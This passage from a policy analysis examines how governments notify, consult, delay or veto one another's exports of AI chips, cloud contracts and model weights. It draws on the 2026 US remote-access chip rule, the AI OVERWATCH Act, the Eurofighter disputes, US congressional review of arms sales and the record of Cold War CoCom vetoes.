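The main chip control of 2026 took effect on 19 November and covers remote access, which means renting chips in someone else's data centre. Such rentals had let Chinese companies use chips abroad that they could not buy. BIS had long advised that US export rules did not apply to this service because the provider ships nothing to the customer (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

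The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will serve, on a large scale, companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The threshold is 12,000,000 in total processing performance, the US government's measure of chips' computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100s. That is 1.5 per cent of the order for 50,000 chips, if those chips were H100s. Linked data centres count together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading the work over several sites.

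The obligation also continues after delivery. If a data centre later starts renting out its chips in a way the rule restricts, the operator must get BIS authorisation for chips it already has, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Suppliers are expected to keep records of the centre's checks on its customers, including their ownership. If a data centre won't provide enough information, that is a red flag the supplier must resolve before going ahead.

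This rule closes part of the gap left by clauses that cover shipments but not rentals. But the United States acted alone. A Malaysian operator that wants to rent chips in Malaysia to a Chinese company may now need permission from Washington, and the Malaysian government has no part in the decision. The rule treats governments mainly as possible sources of leakage. The US Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and it may respond with import restrictions or by adding companies to the Entity List, a trade blacklist.

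The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there. It exempts buyers headquartered in the United States if the exporter reports the transactions. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Singapore more easily than a Singaporean competitor can.

Other governments could comment only after the rule was in force. BIS is accepting public comments until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold must obtain a licence within 90 days of the rule's effective date. That deadline falls about four weeks after comments close, which leaves little time for a foreign government's objection to change anything before operators have to comply.

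The most important consultation over the rule seems to have taken place inside the US government. BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this phrase as a sign that US agencies were split over whether to issue the rule. The rule's legal basis is also open to dispute, because BIS had argued for a new law to regulate remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked the authority.

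The same rule formally rescinded most of the diffusion rule, though BIS kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. The rescission removed the US control-list category for closed model weights, but the June directive showed that Commerce can restrict particular models through an order to their developer. An ally that studied only the published list would have no warning of the next order.

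### Pax Silica and San Francisco

The *Pax Silica Declaration*, the founding text of a US-led initiative on technology supply chains, does not require members to notify or consult one another about licences. The United States launched the initiative in December 2025 with Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel, according to the US-funded broadcaster VOA (2026). The signers recognise the value of working together on "the enforcement of our respective policies" for guarding sensitive technologies, so each government keeps its own policy and the cooperation concerns enforcing it. They also promise to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to advanced technology, and to take complementary actions "as appropriate".

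Its wording also did not protect members from suddenly losing access. The June directive came six months after the launch and covered users from every member country except the United States.

Ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026 (full text in Tulsa Today): the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The Netherlands, home to ASML, and Taiwan, home to TSMC, did not sign. A consultation clause limited to the signers would therefore leave out two of the governments whose refusal could most delay chip supplies.

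The declaration defines the sensitive technologies its signers want to protect. These include goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to AI supply chains, if hostile actors could gain a meaningful military or intelligence advantage by acquiring them. The definition also covers items "whose unauthorized transfer or misuse" could pose significant security risks. A common definition is a useful start, since governments can't consult on sensitive transfers until they agree on what is sensitive. But this one has no list of items, no performance thresholds and no named destinations. It also doesn't settle who authorises a transfer, so if A has licensed the 50,000 chips, A can reply to B's complaint that the transfer was authorised.

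The signers call safeguarding these technologies "a shared endeavor" and resolve to set up working groups. The five proposed groups cover policy frameworks that favour innovation, the adoption of AI in key sectors, supply chain cooperation, safe harbours and security hubs, and the security and resilience of AI. One of the last three could in principle take up notification or consultation, but none is explicitly about export licensing. The text contains no duty to consult or power to object.

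Singapore's case shows how little the declaration constrains a member. BIS announced its data-centre rule on 15 November, the day Singapore signed the declaration. The rule put Singapore on the list of five countries that now need licences because of diversion risks. US officials may have told Singapore privately beforehand, but nothing it had signed entitled it to advance notice.

The declaration also reflects a change in American vocabulary. US documents now often use "super intelligence", or SI, for what most people call artificial intelligence. BIS described the November rule as covering "super intelligence (SI) chips", meaning AI chips. The San Francisco signers didn't all accept the term in the same sense, and a footnote records that for some of them it refers to artificial intelligence. Elsewhere, superintelligence usually means a system far more capable than any human. A supplier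 could use that ambiguity to argue that a clause about SI doesn't apply to an ordinary order of chips.

According to VOA, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng also discussed an emergency mechanism in September 2026 under which each side would notify the other of serious AI incidents, but it was not yet operating in mid-November. The mechanism would cover accidents and misunderstandings, and would give neither side a say over exports.

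### The AI OVERWATCH Act

The proposal closest to a consultation clause, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would give a say to the US Congress rather than to other suppliers. Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it in December 2025. The House version would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress before approving exports of advanced AI chips to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or the Maduro regime in Venezuela. Congress would then have 30 days to review the licence and could block it through a joint resolution of disapproval, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, notes that the procedure copies the one Congress has had for arms sales since 1976.

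According to the sponsors' summary of the bill, Congress could object to a licence, so a licence could go ahead if Congress did nothing. The news outlet MS NOW instead reports that two committees would have to approve each licence. That would be a much stronger check, because inaction would stop the sale.

A joint resolution is a difficult way to object to a licence. Both chambers must pass it, and if the president vetoes it, Congress needs a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override. A veto would be likely, since the licence would come from the president's own administration. According to FDD Action, Congress must enact the resolution within the 30 days. The Constitution gives a president ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a measure, so a president could use up more than a third of the period before Congress could begin to override.

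The notice might matter even without a successful vote, since it would tell Congress about licences before they took effect. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mast released records that month showing that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May. None had shipped by that date. Under the House bill, the committees would have learned of such licences at least 30 days before approval. An allied government would have no right to the same notice. If it found out, it could lobby members of Congress, as companies and campaigners do.

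The House committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, but a different version advanced through the Senate. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, announced in July that his AI OVERWATCH Act was in the Senate's annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. According to his summary in WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), it would prohibit exports of the most advanced AI chips to countries of concern for 18 months. Before approving licences for less advanced AI chips, Commerce would have to certify to Congress that the exports would not reduce US supply, divert foundry capacity, break existing controls or help unauthorised users gain remote access. The summary includes no power for Congress to block a licence, and certification would leave the decision with Commerce.

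According to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026), the House passed its own defence bill on 22 July without comparable provisions. Negotiators from the two chambers then had to agree on a common text. On 4 December Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported that the last lawmaker whose approval they needed had agreed to include the AI OVERWATCH Act. The final text was not yet public, and neither chamber had voted on it.

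Lau and colleagues describe the revised act as a permanent bar on China buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely, while Eastland describes a ban of at least 18 months on Blackwell-class chips. Neither mentions the joint resolution, so Congress may have replaced the power to block individual licences with a general ban, which would leave no licences to review for the chips it covers.

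The MATCH Act, a measure on chipmaking tools in the same package, does provide for US talks with key allies. After those talks, the administration would have to impose controls on sales abroad by the allies' companies. The allies could discuss restrictions on their own exports but would have no matching right to question an American sale.

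## How can one government block or delay another's deal?

A government can hold up another country's sale without an explicit veto. Contracts carry penalties for late delivery and buyers can go elsewhere, so the right to be consulted, or the power to license one part of the product, may be enough to obstruct a deal. Six techniques cover most of what an objecting government can do, and each depends on wording that a careful drafter could remove.

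### Using the timetable

Suppose B learns in March that A's company is negotiating to sell the 50,000 chips to the company in D. B doesn't call for talks until September, after the two companies have signed and the buyer has paid a deposit. A's company now faces penalties if it delivers late, and the buyer starts to doubt its supplier. Waiting also has drawbacks for the objector. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026) notes that lawmakers do better to stop a sale before the parties sign, because cancelling a valid contract can damage relations with the buyer and leave the government liable.

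One government can hold up another's deal whenever a clause gives it a right to talks but sets no deadline for requesting them. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's general consultation clause leaves the timing to each supplier. The *Agreement on Defence Export Controls* (UK government, 2025), a treaty between France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom, is stricter. An exporter must inform its partners "well in advance of the start of formal negotiations", and a partner that means to object has at most two months to say so. But the treaty has no rule that silence counts as consent, so an objection in the third month would break the treaty but might still hold up the sale. Article 14 of the EU's dual-use regulation does count silence as consent.

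A standstill makes delay even easier if the clause sets no end date. US arms sales law does set one. The administration must wait 30 days after notifying Congress, or 15 days for sales to close allies, and the period keeps running during a congressional recess.

An objecting government can extend even a fixed period if it controls when the period starts. On the last day, B might reply that it can't judge the sale without knowing who owns the buyer, and claim that the period begins only when A answers. The defence export treaty leaves room for this claim. Its two months run from the date a partner "is informed", but the exporter must also hand over "the necessary information" for the partner's analysis, and the treaty doesn't list what that includes. A drafter could close this gap by attaching a standard form to the clause, starting the period when A submits the form, and allowing B one pause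 of fixed length.

Restarting a review is sometimes legitimate. Under US law, if the administration upgrades a weapon beyond the version it described to Congress, and the change exceeds certain values, it must notify Congress again as though the upgrade were a separate sale. Without a rule like that, a government could get a modest chip through review and then ship a better one.

### Refusing first

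B can also prepare its objection before A has a deal. If a company in B applies to sell similar chips to the same buyer, B can refuse the licence and notify the other members. Under a no-undercut rule, A must then consult B before it approves its own sale. B gives up little if its company never expected to win the order, and B could encourage a friendly company to apply.

The Australia Group's wording allows this because it sets no time limit for the refusal or the consultation. The EU's rules are harder to exploit because they include periodic reviews and a short deadline for replies. A clause could also apply only to refusals of applications backed by a real order. Members keep most refusal notices confidential, so outsiders would struggle to tell a tactical refusal from a sincere one. In any case, B gains only a right to be consulted.

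### Withholding a component

A government has much more power over another government's deal if its own industry makes part of the product. The main example is the Eurofighter Typhoon, a combat aircraft that Germany, Britain, Italy and Spain build together.

In a 2006 reply to members of parliament, the Bundestag's *Lieferung von Eurofighter Kampfflugzeugen an Saudi-Arabien* (2006), the German government said that an agreement of October 1986 forbids the Eurofighter partners to hinder one another's sales of jointly developed products. By its account, a country that refuses to supply its share must let the selling partner set up another source and, if necessary, must pay for it. Press reports, such as AFP's *Germany ready to sell Eurofighter jets to Saudi Arabia* (2024), usually say instead that each partner has a veto.

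Germany's power came from its own export law. German companies need a German licence for every part they send to a partner, whether the finished aircraft stays there or goes to a third country. Those parts include the centre fuselage, the engine and pieces of the cockpit. The members who asked the question estimated the German share of production at about 30 per cent. Britain could therefore be unable to build the jet even if it was entitled to sell it.

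The partners' current rules are less certain. Roger Freeman, a British defence minister, told Parliament in 1994 that during the development phase the partners could require industry to refrain from a sale, or could attach conditions to it (Hansard (1994)). A 2023 German reply, also published by the Bundestag, lists seven Eurofighter memoranda signed between 1986 and 1997 and amended several times since. The governments have never published them. The German government did not answer when asked directly whether the memoranda contain a veto or provide for damages.

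#### Saudi Arabia

Britain agreed terms with Saudi Arabia for 72 Typhoon fighter jets in 2006. The German government told its parliament that neither country had consulted Germany beforehand. In March 2018 Saudi Arabia signed a memorandum of intent for 48 more, according to European Security & Defence's *Berlin lifts KSA Typhoon veto* (2024). But that October Germany halted arms exports to the kingdom because of the killing of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in Istanbul.

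Germany's halt also covered Meteor air-to-air missiles for Saudi Arabia, according to a French press report relayed by Janes. The missiles' propulsion comes from a German subsidiary of their maker, MBDA. Saudi Arabia had reportedly signed a $1.1 billion contract for Meteors several years earlier, so the block applied to an existing order.

Germany's next government, a coalition formed in 2021, ruled out arms exports to countries fighting in Yemen, where Saudi Arabia led a military campaign. According to the opposition's account in the Bundestag's *Eurofighter-Kauf Saudi-Arabiens bei Großbritannien*, German media reported in July 2023 that Berlin had refused to approve the jets for the rest of the parliamentary term. A state secretary in the economics ministry had already spoken of "enormous pressure" from the partner countries. The government would neither confirm nor explain the refusal,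 because it informs parliament of the licences it finally approves, not pending cases.

Britain looked for a way around Germany's block on the sale. Aviation Week's *UK Prime Minister Lobbying Germany Over Eurofighter Sale To Saudi Arabia* says British and German newspapers reported that London was considering a legal clause that could temporarily force Germany out of the programme and move its work to the other partners. The clause resembles the 1986 rule on alternative sources. Britain does not seem to have used it. A new production line for a fuselage section takes time to build and certify, so threatening to use the clause was probably more useful than using it.

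On 7 January 2024 the German foreign minister, Annalena Baerbock, announced that Berlin would no longer oppose the sale, ending five years and three months of opposition. She said the decision reflected how the Middle East had changed since the Hamas attack of October 2023, and pointed to Saudi Arabia's role in the region's security. Analysts quoted in Shephard's *Sky high diplomacy* gave more weight to pressure from Britain and Italy. The state secretary's remark, made months before the attack, supports their view, though the attack may have given the government a reason it could defend in public.

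Germany's consent did not lead to an order. In February 2026 BAE Systems, the British manufacturer, was still in discussions, according to FlightGlobal's *BAE officials upbeat over follow-on Typhoon prospect with Saudi Arabia*, and Riyadh was also looking at American and French aircraft. In September the US State Department approved a possible sale of 48 F-35 fighters to Saudi Arabia for $24.3 billion (Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Department of States approves potential $24.3 billion sale* (2026)). BAE doesn't expect the F-35 to displace the Typhoon, and Saudi Arabia might have hesitated even without a German objection. Still, the delay gave BAE's competitors more than five years to make their case.

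#### Turkey

Dnevni avaz's *Njemačka odobrila prodaju borbenih aviona Eurofighter Turskoj*, citing Der Spiegel, reports that Turkey made a preliminary request for 40 Typhoons in March 2023. Germany's Security Council, the cabinet committee that decides on arms exports, blocked the request because of tensions between Turkey and Greece, according to Bloomberg's *UK, Turkey Sign Eurofighter Deal After Germany Gives Nod* (2025). Berlin approved it on 23 July 2025, the day Britain and Turkey signed a preliminary agreement. The block delayed the deal by at most 28 months, since processing the request would have taken some of that time anyway.

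The approval came under Chancellor Friedrich Merz, who had taken office in May. The change of government is the clearest difference between the refusal and the consent. Unlike Saudi Arabia, Turkey went on to buy jets, ordering 20 by the end of the year.

A partner can avoid repeating such disputes by consenting in advance. The UK government's *Open general export licence military goods collaborative project Typhoon* covers parts for ten named governments, including those of Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

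### The Franco-German agreement

When Germany stopped selling arms to Saudi Arabia and France did not, Berlin gained an effective veto over systems the two countries built together, according to DW's *Germany, France reach arms export deal*. In October 2019 President Emmanuel Macron and Chancellor Angela Merkel agreed on rules to limit that veto. Sprenger (2019), in *Can a new Franco-German export agreement clear the air*, reports that the pact took effect later that month. France, Germany and Spain signed a treaty version, the Agreement on Defence Export Controls, on 17 September 2021, and it entered into force on 9 June 2022. The United Kingdom acceded on 5 December 2025, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement on Defence Export Controls* (2023).

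The treaty treats joint government programmes differently from parts that a company buys abroad. For bought-in parts, it sets a threshold of 20 per cent of the value of the finished system, excluding maintenance, spare parts, training and repairs. If a French company builds a $100 million system with $15 million of German parts, the parts fall below the threshold and Germany must license them without delay. It can refuse only in an exceptional situation, when the export compromises its "direct interests or its national security".

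The 20 per cent rule would not have stopped Germany from blocking the sale of Typhoons to Saudi Arabia. Germany's share was probably above the threshold, and the treaty excludes engines and complete airframes for combat aircraft from the rule, whatever their value. Joint programmes like the Eurofighter come under Article 1, which can cover existing programmes as well as new ones, according to the UK government's *Guidance on Agreement on Defence Export Controls* (2026). Under Article 1, a partner may oppose a sale only on the same exceptional grounds. It must object within two months, enter high-level talks at once and "make every effort to propose alternative solutions".

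If this article had applied in 2018, Germany would have had to argue that jets for Saudi Arabia harmed Germany itself, which is harder than arguing that they might harm Yemenis. But "direct interests" is undefined, and Article 1 does not set out what happens if the talks fail. The German parts would still have needed German licences, so a determined German government could have kept withholding them. Italy, the fourth Eurofighter partner, has not joined the treaty.

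### Trading the objection

B may care less about the buyer than about something else it wants from A, such as a lower tariff or a share in a new factory. It objects to the chip sale and tells A what would change its mind. The EU's Article 14(1) allows this, because a member state can block another's licence without giving reasons. The defence treaty's duty to propose alternative solutions could encourage such a bargain, since the alternatives don't have to concern the sale.

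A clause can discourage governments from using objections as bargaining leverage by listing the permitted grounds and requiring the objector to state its grounds in writing. The grounds have to be narrow, because a government could easily present a commercial grievance as one of its "direct interests". Documented bargains are hard to find, as neither side has much reason to publish one. The nearest parallel in AI is the US agreement with the United Arab Emirates, in which chip exports came alongside a promise to invest in America, although Washington was bargaining with its own export licence rather than an objection to another government's.

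### How Congress reviews arms sales

The US Congress has reviewed its own government's arms sales for half a century, so it has a longer record of objections than any export regime. The comparison with disputes between supplier governments is loose, because Congress and the executive branch are bound by the same constitution. The record still shows how deals can be delayed, and the House version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would copy the procedure for chips.

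The Arms Export Control Act requires the president to notify Congress of sales above certain values, which for most countries are $14 million for major defence equipment and $50 million for other defence articles and services. Congress can then prohibit the sale within 15 or 30 days, depending on the buyer, by passing a joint resolution of disapproval. Special rules help a resolution reach a vote in the Senate. The act has no similar rule for forcing one out of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, so the majority there can more easily hold it back.

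No such resolution has ever stopped a sale. In 1986 both chambers voted by large majorities to block missiles for Saudi Arabia, but President Ronald Reagan vetoed the resolution and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding the veto. In 2019 both chambers passed three resolutions against arms for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. President Donald Trump vetoed all three, and the Senate again failed to override. More recent attempts didn't reach the president. In April 2026 senators voted 59–40 and 63–36 against advancing resolutions on bulldozers and bombs for Israel, according to Reuters' *Many Senate Dems Join GOP Backing of Israel Military Sales* (2026).

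The votes have had some effect on the terms. Reagan dropped the shoulder-fired Stinger missiles from the package on the day of his 1986 veto, and the sale of the other missiles went ahead. Five years earlier, he had won a Senate vote on radar planes for Saudi Arabia only after making written commitments about the sale. In 2016, senators failed to advance a resolution against selling F-16 fighters to Pakistan, but lawmakers' objections to subsidising the purchase led the administration to ask Pakistan to pay for it, and Pakistan let the offer expire.

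#### Informal holds

Before formally notifying Congress of an arms sale, the State Department sends an informal notice to the Senate Foreign Relations and House Foreign Affairs committees. The practice dates to a 1976 Defense Department letter, and since 2012 the informal notice has normally come 20 to 40 days before the formal one. The chair or senior minority member of either committee can then place a hold on the sale, as the Stimson Center's *Eroding What's Left of Congressional Arms Transfer Oversight* explains. No law requires the department to respect a hold, but it generally has. A hold needs no majority and has no deadline, and the member who placed it can prolong the delay by asking for more information until satisfied.

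Congressional holds on arms transfers could last more than a year. In May 2019, the administration pushed through 22 transfers to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan, worth about $8.1 billion. Lawmakers had placed holds on 15 of them, and six of the holds had lasted that long, according to the State Department inspector general's *Review of the Department of State’s Role in Arms Transfers* (2020). The Arms Control Association described other reviews in 2020 that had run two to eight months past their deadlines.

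Holds have delayed at least 15 sales, while formal votes have stopped none. This comparison overstates the effect of holds, because delaying a sale is less than stopping it, and all 15 sales were eventually approved. No full count is available because the process is confidential and the public mostly learns of a hold when a lawmaker announces one.

The administration can get around a hold in two ways. It can declare an emergency, which waives the review period. The law doesn't define the term, and the inspector general found that the 2019 declaration met the legal requirements but didn't judge whether there had been an emergency. Administrations of both parties have used the waiver since, and in May 2026 it covered more than $8.6 billion of sales to Israel, Qatar, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates (Reuters' *US bypasses congressional review for military sales of $8.6 billion* (2026)). The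 administration can also formally notify Congress despite the hold. It did this in early 2026 with over $6 billion of arms for Israel, and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, had one hour's warning, according to Jewish Insider's *Meeks says Trump WH sidestepped congressional review on arms sale to Israel* (2026).

The Los Angeles Times judged in *Top Democrat places hold on Trump administration’s plan to sell heavy bombs* (2026) that the hold Meeks placed on 40,000 heavy bombs for Israel in September 2026 would probably not affect the sale. Such holds worked for years because the department chose to respect them, and an objector who relies only on custom can lose that power as soon as the other side stops cooperating.

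The Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027, so they will be able to bring resolutions out of the House committee. They will have at least 255 House seats and 55 Senate seats, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

An exporter can also keep sales below the threshold for notice. Axios' *IG report* (2020) cites 4,221 such transfers to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates under the first Trump administration, worth an estimated $11.2 billion. The inspector general found that they included guided-bomb components, which lawmakers had put on hold in larger sales. The law allowed this because it counts each transaction separately.

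### Chips, cloud contracts and weights

The table applies the six techniques to three kinds of AI transfer. In each case B objects to a transfer from A to a company in D.

| Technique | Order for 50,000 chips | Cloud contract | Copy of model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling talks late | Strong once the factory has reserved capacity and the buyer has paid | Weak at the start, since access can begin at once; stronger at renewal | Useless after the first copy leaves |
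| Standstill | Customs can hold the goods | The provider must suspend the account | Must begin before any transfer |
| Asking for more information | Who owns the buyer, where the chips will go | Can recur as the provider's customers change | Security of the storage, results of safety tests |
| Refusing first | Loses force as new chips replace the refused ones | Hard to say which contracts are "identical" | Needs a comparable model that B has refused to supply |
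| Withholding a component | Memory, chipmaking tools | The chips in the data centre | The chips or the original model used in training |
| Trading the objection | B's bargaining power lasts until delivery | Lasts as long as the contract | Ends with the transfer |

For chips, withholding a component is the strongest of the six methods. South Korea could refuse a licence for the memory that goes into each processor, much as Germany did for the Typhoon's fuselage. The Netherlands would find this harder, because ASML's lithography machines stay in the factory and the finished chip need not contain any Dutch part. It would have to attach conditions when it licenses the machines, or adopt something like the US foreign direct product rule.

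A threshold like the treaty's 20 per cent would suit this trade badly because it measures the value of the parts inside the product. A machine essential to making the chip would not count. Negotiators could instead name the critical items, as the treaty does for aircraft engines. The 1986 Eurofighter remedy, an alternative source at the refusing state's expense, would also fail for the most advanced lithography, which has only one maker. Buyers may look for designs that avoid such suppliers, as some European arms makers have done with German parts.

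Delays as long as those in Europe would defeat the purpose of a chip order. Germany held up Turkey's jet order for up to 28 months, and Turkey still wanted the jets. In that time, the computing power sold worldwide each quarter would grow more than eightfold at Epoch AI's estimated rate of 2.5-fold a year. Even a standstill fixed at a few weeks would therefore need a firm end date and whatever safeguards against abuse the parties can agree on.

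B has less chance to block a cloud contract before it starts but more chances to stop it afterwards, because the provider can cut off access on any day, whereas nobody can easily recall chips from D. A provider could escape a notice requirement by splitting one large contract among subsidiaries, as the small arms transfers escaped notice in Washington. To prevent this, the clause would have to count everything that one customer and its affiliates rent across all providers, and the providers would have to share that information with their governments.

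For model weights, any technique that relies on delay must take effect before the transfer. If A's developer sends D a copy on the day it notifies B, a 30-day right to object would come too late. A clause would need a duty to notify and a standstill that begins with the notice. B's control over a component could help only if B's chips trained the model or the developer built on a model from B, and only if B attached conditions when it supplied the chips or model.

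## What happened when every member had a veto?

The closest precedent for a veto over individual transfers is CoCom, the Cold War committee that preceded the Wassenaar Arrangement. It operated from January 1950 to March 1994, and its embargo covered China as well as the Soviet bloc. The United States, Britain, France, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg founded it, and it had 17 members by the end.

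CoCom rested on a gentlemen's agreement, and its members had no legal duty to follow its decisions, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). It met in an annex of the US embassy in Paris with a staff of about 20 (Lipson, *The Reincarnation of CoCom*, 1999). Members kept its work secret. West German officials told OTA that a formal organisation would probably collapse, because France would not acknowledge it in public and national parliaments would have to debate the embargo. A published agreement on AI chips would have to get through the same kind of debate.

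### How a sale reached the committee

CoCom kept three lists, for munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods. The industrial list covered dual-use items such as computers and jet engines and caused most of the disputes. Members embargoed the items in its strictest category. A member could sell one of these items to a communist country only if the committee unanimously granted an exception, so any member could block the sale.

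Suppose CoCom still existed, AI chips were on its embargo list and D was a communist country. A's company would ask its government for permission to export the 50,000 chips. If A supported the sale, it would send a request to Paris, where the delegates met every week. B could stop the order by objecting. It could also approve the sale with conditions, such as limits on how D used the chips or the substitution of less capable ones.

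Less sensitive goods were easier to export. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) describes an intermediate group that members could approve under "favorable consideration", and a lower one, "administrative exceptions", that each government licensed at its own discretion. GAO's *Export Controls* (1979) reports that administrative exceptions came to about $100 million a year in the late 1970s, compared with about $200 million for sales that the whole committee had reviewed. Governments were supposed to report administrative exceptions monthly, but their reports were 18 months late on average, and US officials barely looked at the ones they received.

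A government whose export was vetoed in Paris could still go ahead by declaring a "national interest exception". A State Department official told OTA that members had done this about 12 times in 30 years. More often, a government kept an awkward case away from the committee. When Britain first proposed selling Harrier jets to China, it bypassed the committee and dealt with its allies at a higher political level.

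### How often members refused

The table gives OTA's figures for the exception requests of 1974 to 1977.

| Year | Requests | Of these, from the US | Approved | Refused | Withdrawn | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 567 | 1,243 | 12 | 16 | 109 |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 798 | 1,646 | 22 | 36 | 94 |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 457 | 884 | 36 | 36 | 101 |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 419 | 836 | 31 | 44 | 176 |

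Over the four years, the committee refused 101 of 5,322 requests, or about 2 per cent. The United States objected in 30 of the 31 cases that failed in 1977. The Jamestown Foundation (2023) also finds that the United States used the veto more than any other member.

The United States was also the largest applicant, with 42 per cent of the requests, partly because its companies led the world in computers. The committee refused none of the 876 requests that the United States submitted in 1976 and 1977, but refused 67 of the 1,268 from the other members. These figures alone don't show favouritism, because US agencies judged American applications by the same criteria as foreign ones before sending them to the committee in Paris, and probably rejected the weakest themselves.

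A refusal rate of 2 per cent makes the veto look weaker than it was, because it leaves out withdrawn requests and sales that companies never applied for. Companies had little reason to apply if they expected Washington to block a sale, and a government could withdraw a request that was going badly. In 1976 members withdrew requests worth $187 million, more than the $162 million that the committee approved. The average withdrawn request was worth over $5 million, against less than $200,000 for an approved one. A few very large deals may explain the difference, and some of the withdrawn deals could have failed for commercial reasons.

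A single member could also use its veto to ban exports of embargoed goods almost completely. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States persuaded its partners to allow no exceptions for embargoed goods going to the Soviet Union, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* (1987). Since one objection was enough to block a request, the United States could have had much the same effect by refusing every request itself.

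### Delay as refusal

CoCom's rules called for a decision within 18 days of a request. If the members had not decided by then, they took up the case again two weeks later, and after that the requesting government could extend it week by week. Because silence did not count as consent, a member that "reserved" its opinion could hold up a sale without voting against it.

The United States did this far more than anyone else. In the first half of 1977 it had to decide on 202 requests. It met the first discussion date in 41 cases and the two-week extension in another 31, so it was late on nearly two-thirds of the requests.

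GAO examined 76 requests that the committee settled in the second half of that year. Among the cases with usable records that needed no separate US licence, the United States reserved its opinion for an average of 36 days, while every other member averaged less than one day. GAO had included every refusal and withdrawal but only a fifth of the approvals submitted that year, so the 36-day average overstates the usual wait. For those approvals alone, the US average was nine days.

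Requests that included American parts took longer, because the exporter also needed a US re-export licence. Refused, withdrawn and long-running cases took an average of 287 days if they needed this licence and 109 if they did not. Even 109 days would be a serious delay for an order of AI chips, which quickly become outdated.

Much of the delay came from the US government's internal review. The State Department could give the committee an answer only if Defense, Commerce, Energy and the Treasury agreed, so each department in effect had a veto over the US answer. Some of the officials did not know that CoCom had deadlines. The US delegate in Paris often couldn't tell the other members why a case was stuck, so they had nothing to tell their exporters.

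Other governments were also sometimes responsible for delays. In five of the cases that the United States held for more than 90 days, American officials said the request lacked essential information. The governments that submitted those requests took between 85 and 266 days to supply it. Some US officials also suspected that their partners left the detailed review to Washington, which then took the blame for the delay.

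### Did Washington use its veto to help American companies?

Other members often suspected that a veto had a commercial motive. French officials told the US Office of Technology Assessment that a country without a product would block a competitor's sale until its own industry caught up. One summed up the attitude as "I shall prevent you from selling it until I acquire the product too".

The best-known example was a German plan to build a $600 million nuclear power plant in Kaliningrad, in the Soviet Union. The United States and Britain objected in CoCom in January 1975 because the Soviets had not agreed to international inspection of their nuclear facilities. West Germany also feared that Washington would cut off its enriched uranium. In March 1976 the German government announced that the project was dead. Many suspected that the United States really wanted to protect Westinghouse, which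 competed with the German builder for reactor sales and was reportedly interested in the Soviet market.

The case does not clearly support this suspicion. The official reason for abandoning the plant was a disagreement over supplying its electricity to West Berlin. German officials and businesspeople later disagreed about whether CoCom had approved the project.

American officials replied that their controls lost American companies business. In July 1978 President Jimmy Carter refused the US company Sperry-Univac a licence to sell a computer to TASS, the Soviet news agency. He reversed the decision in April 1979, but a French company won the contract. Some Europeans still saw this as a commercial trick, in which Washington withheld a licence until foreign competitors lost interest and then granted it, but the outcome fits the American account better.

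By the late 1970s some partners blamed the cumbersome American review process rather than commercial motives. The 1987 National Academies panel looked for evidence, especially during its visits to Europe and Asia, that Washington had used the exceptions process for unfair advantage, and found none. The panel was American, but it asked the people with the most reason to complain, so its failure to find a case is some evidence against the charge. It isn't conclusive, because a government could present a commercial objection as a technical one and the committee's records were secret.

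The process could also leak commercial information without any member intending it. Smaller governments lacked technical experts, so they asked their own industries for advice on other countries' requests. They removed confidential details first, but the advisers could still learn something about a competitor's sale. An AI clause would carry the same risk if B's government asked a local chip company to assess A's order.

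US re-export licensing also gave foreign companies a reason to stop buying American parts. At least three governments required their exporters to get the US licence before applying to CoCom, and some companies looked for or developed substitutes to avoid the wait.

### The sale that nobody could veto

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union bought advanced milling machines from Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company half-owned by Toshiba, and computer controls for them from Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker. The machines could cut smoother submarine propellers, which make less noise. CoCom's members had banned selling the Soviet bloc machine tools with three or more independently controlled axes, and the machines in the first deal, in April 1981, had nine.

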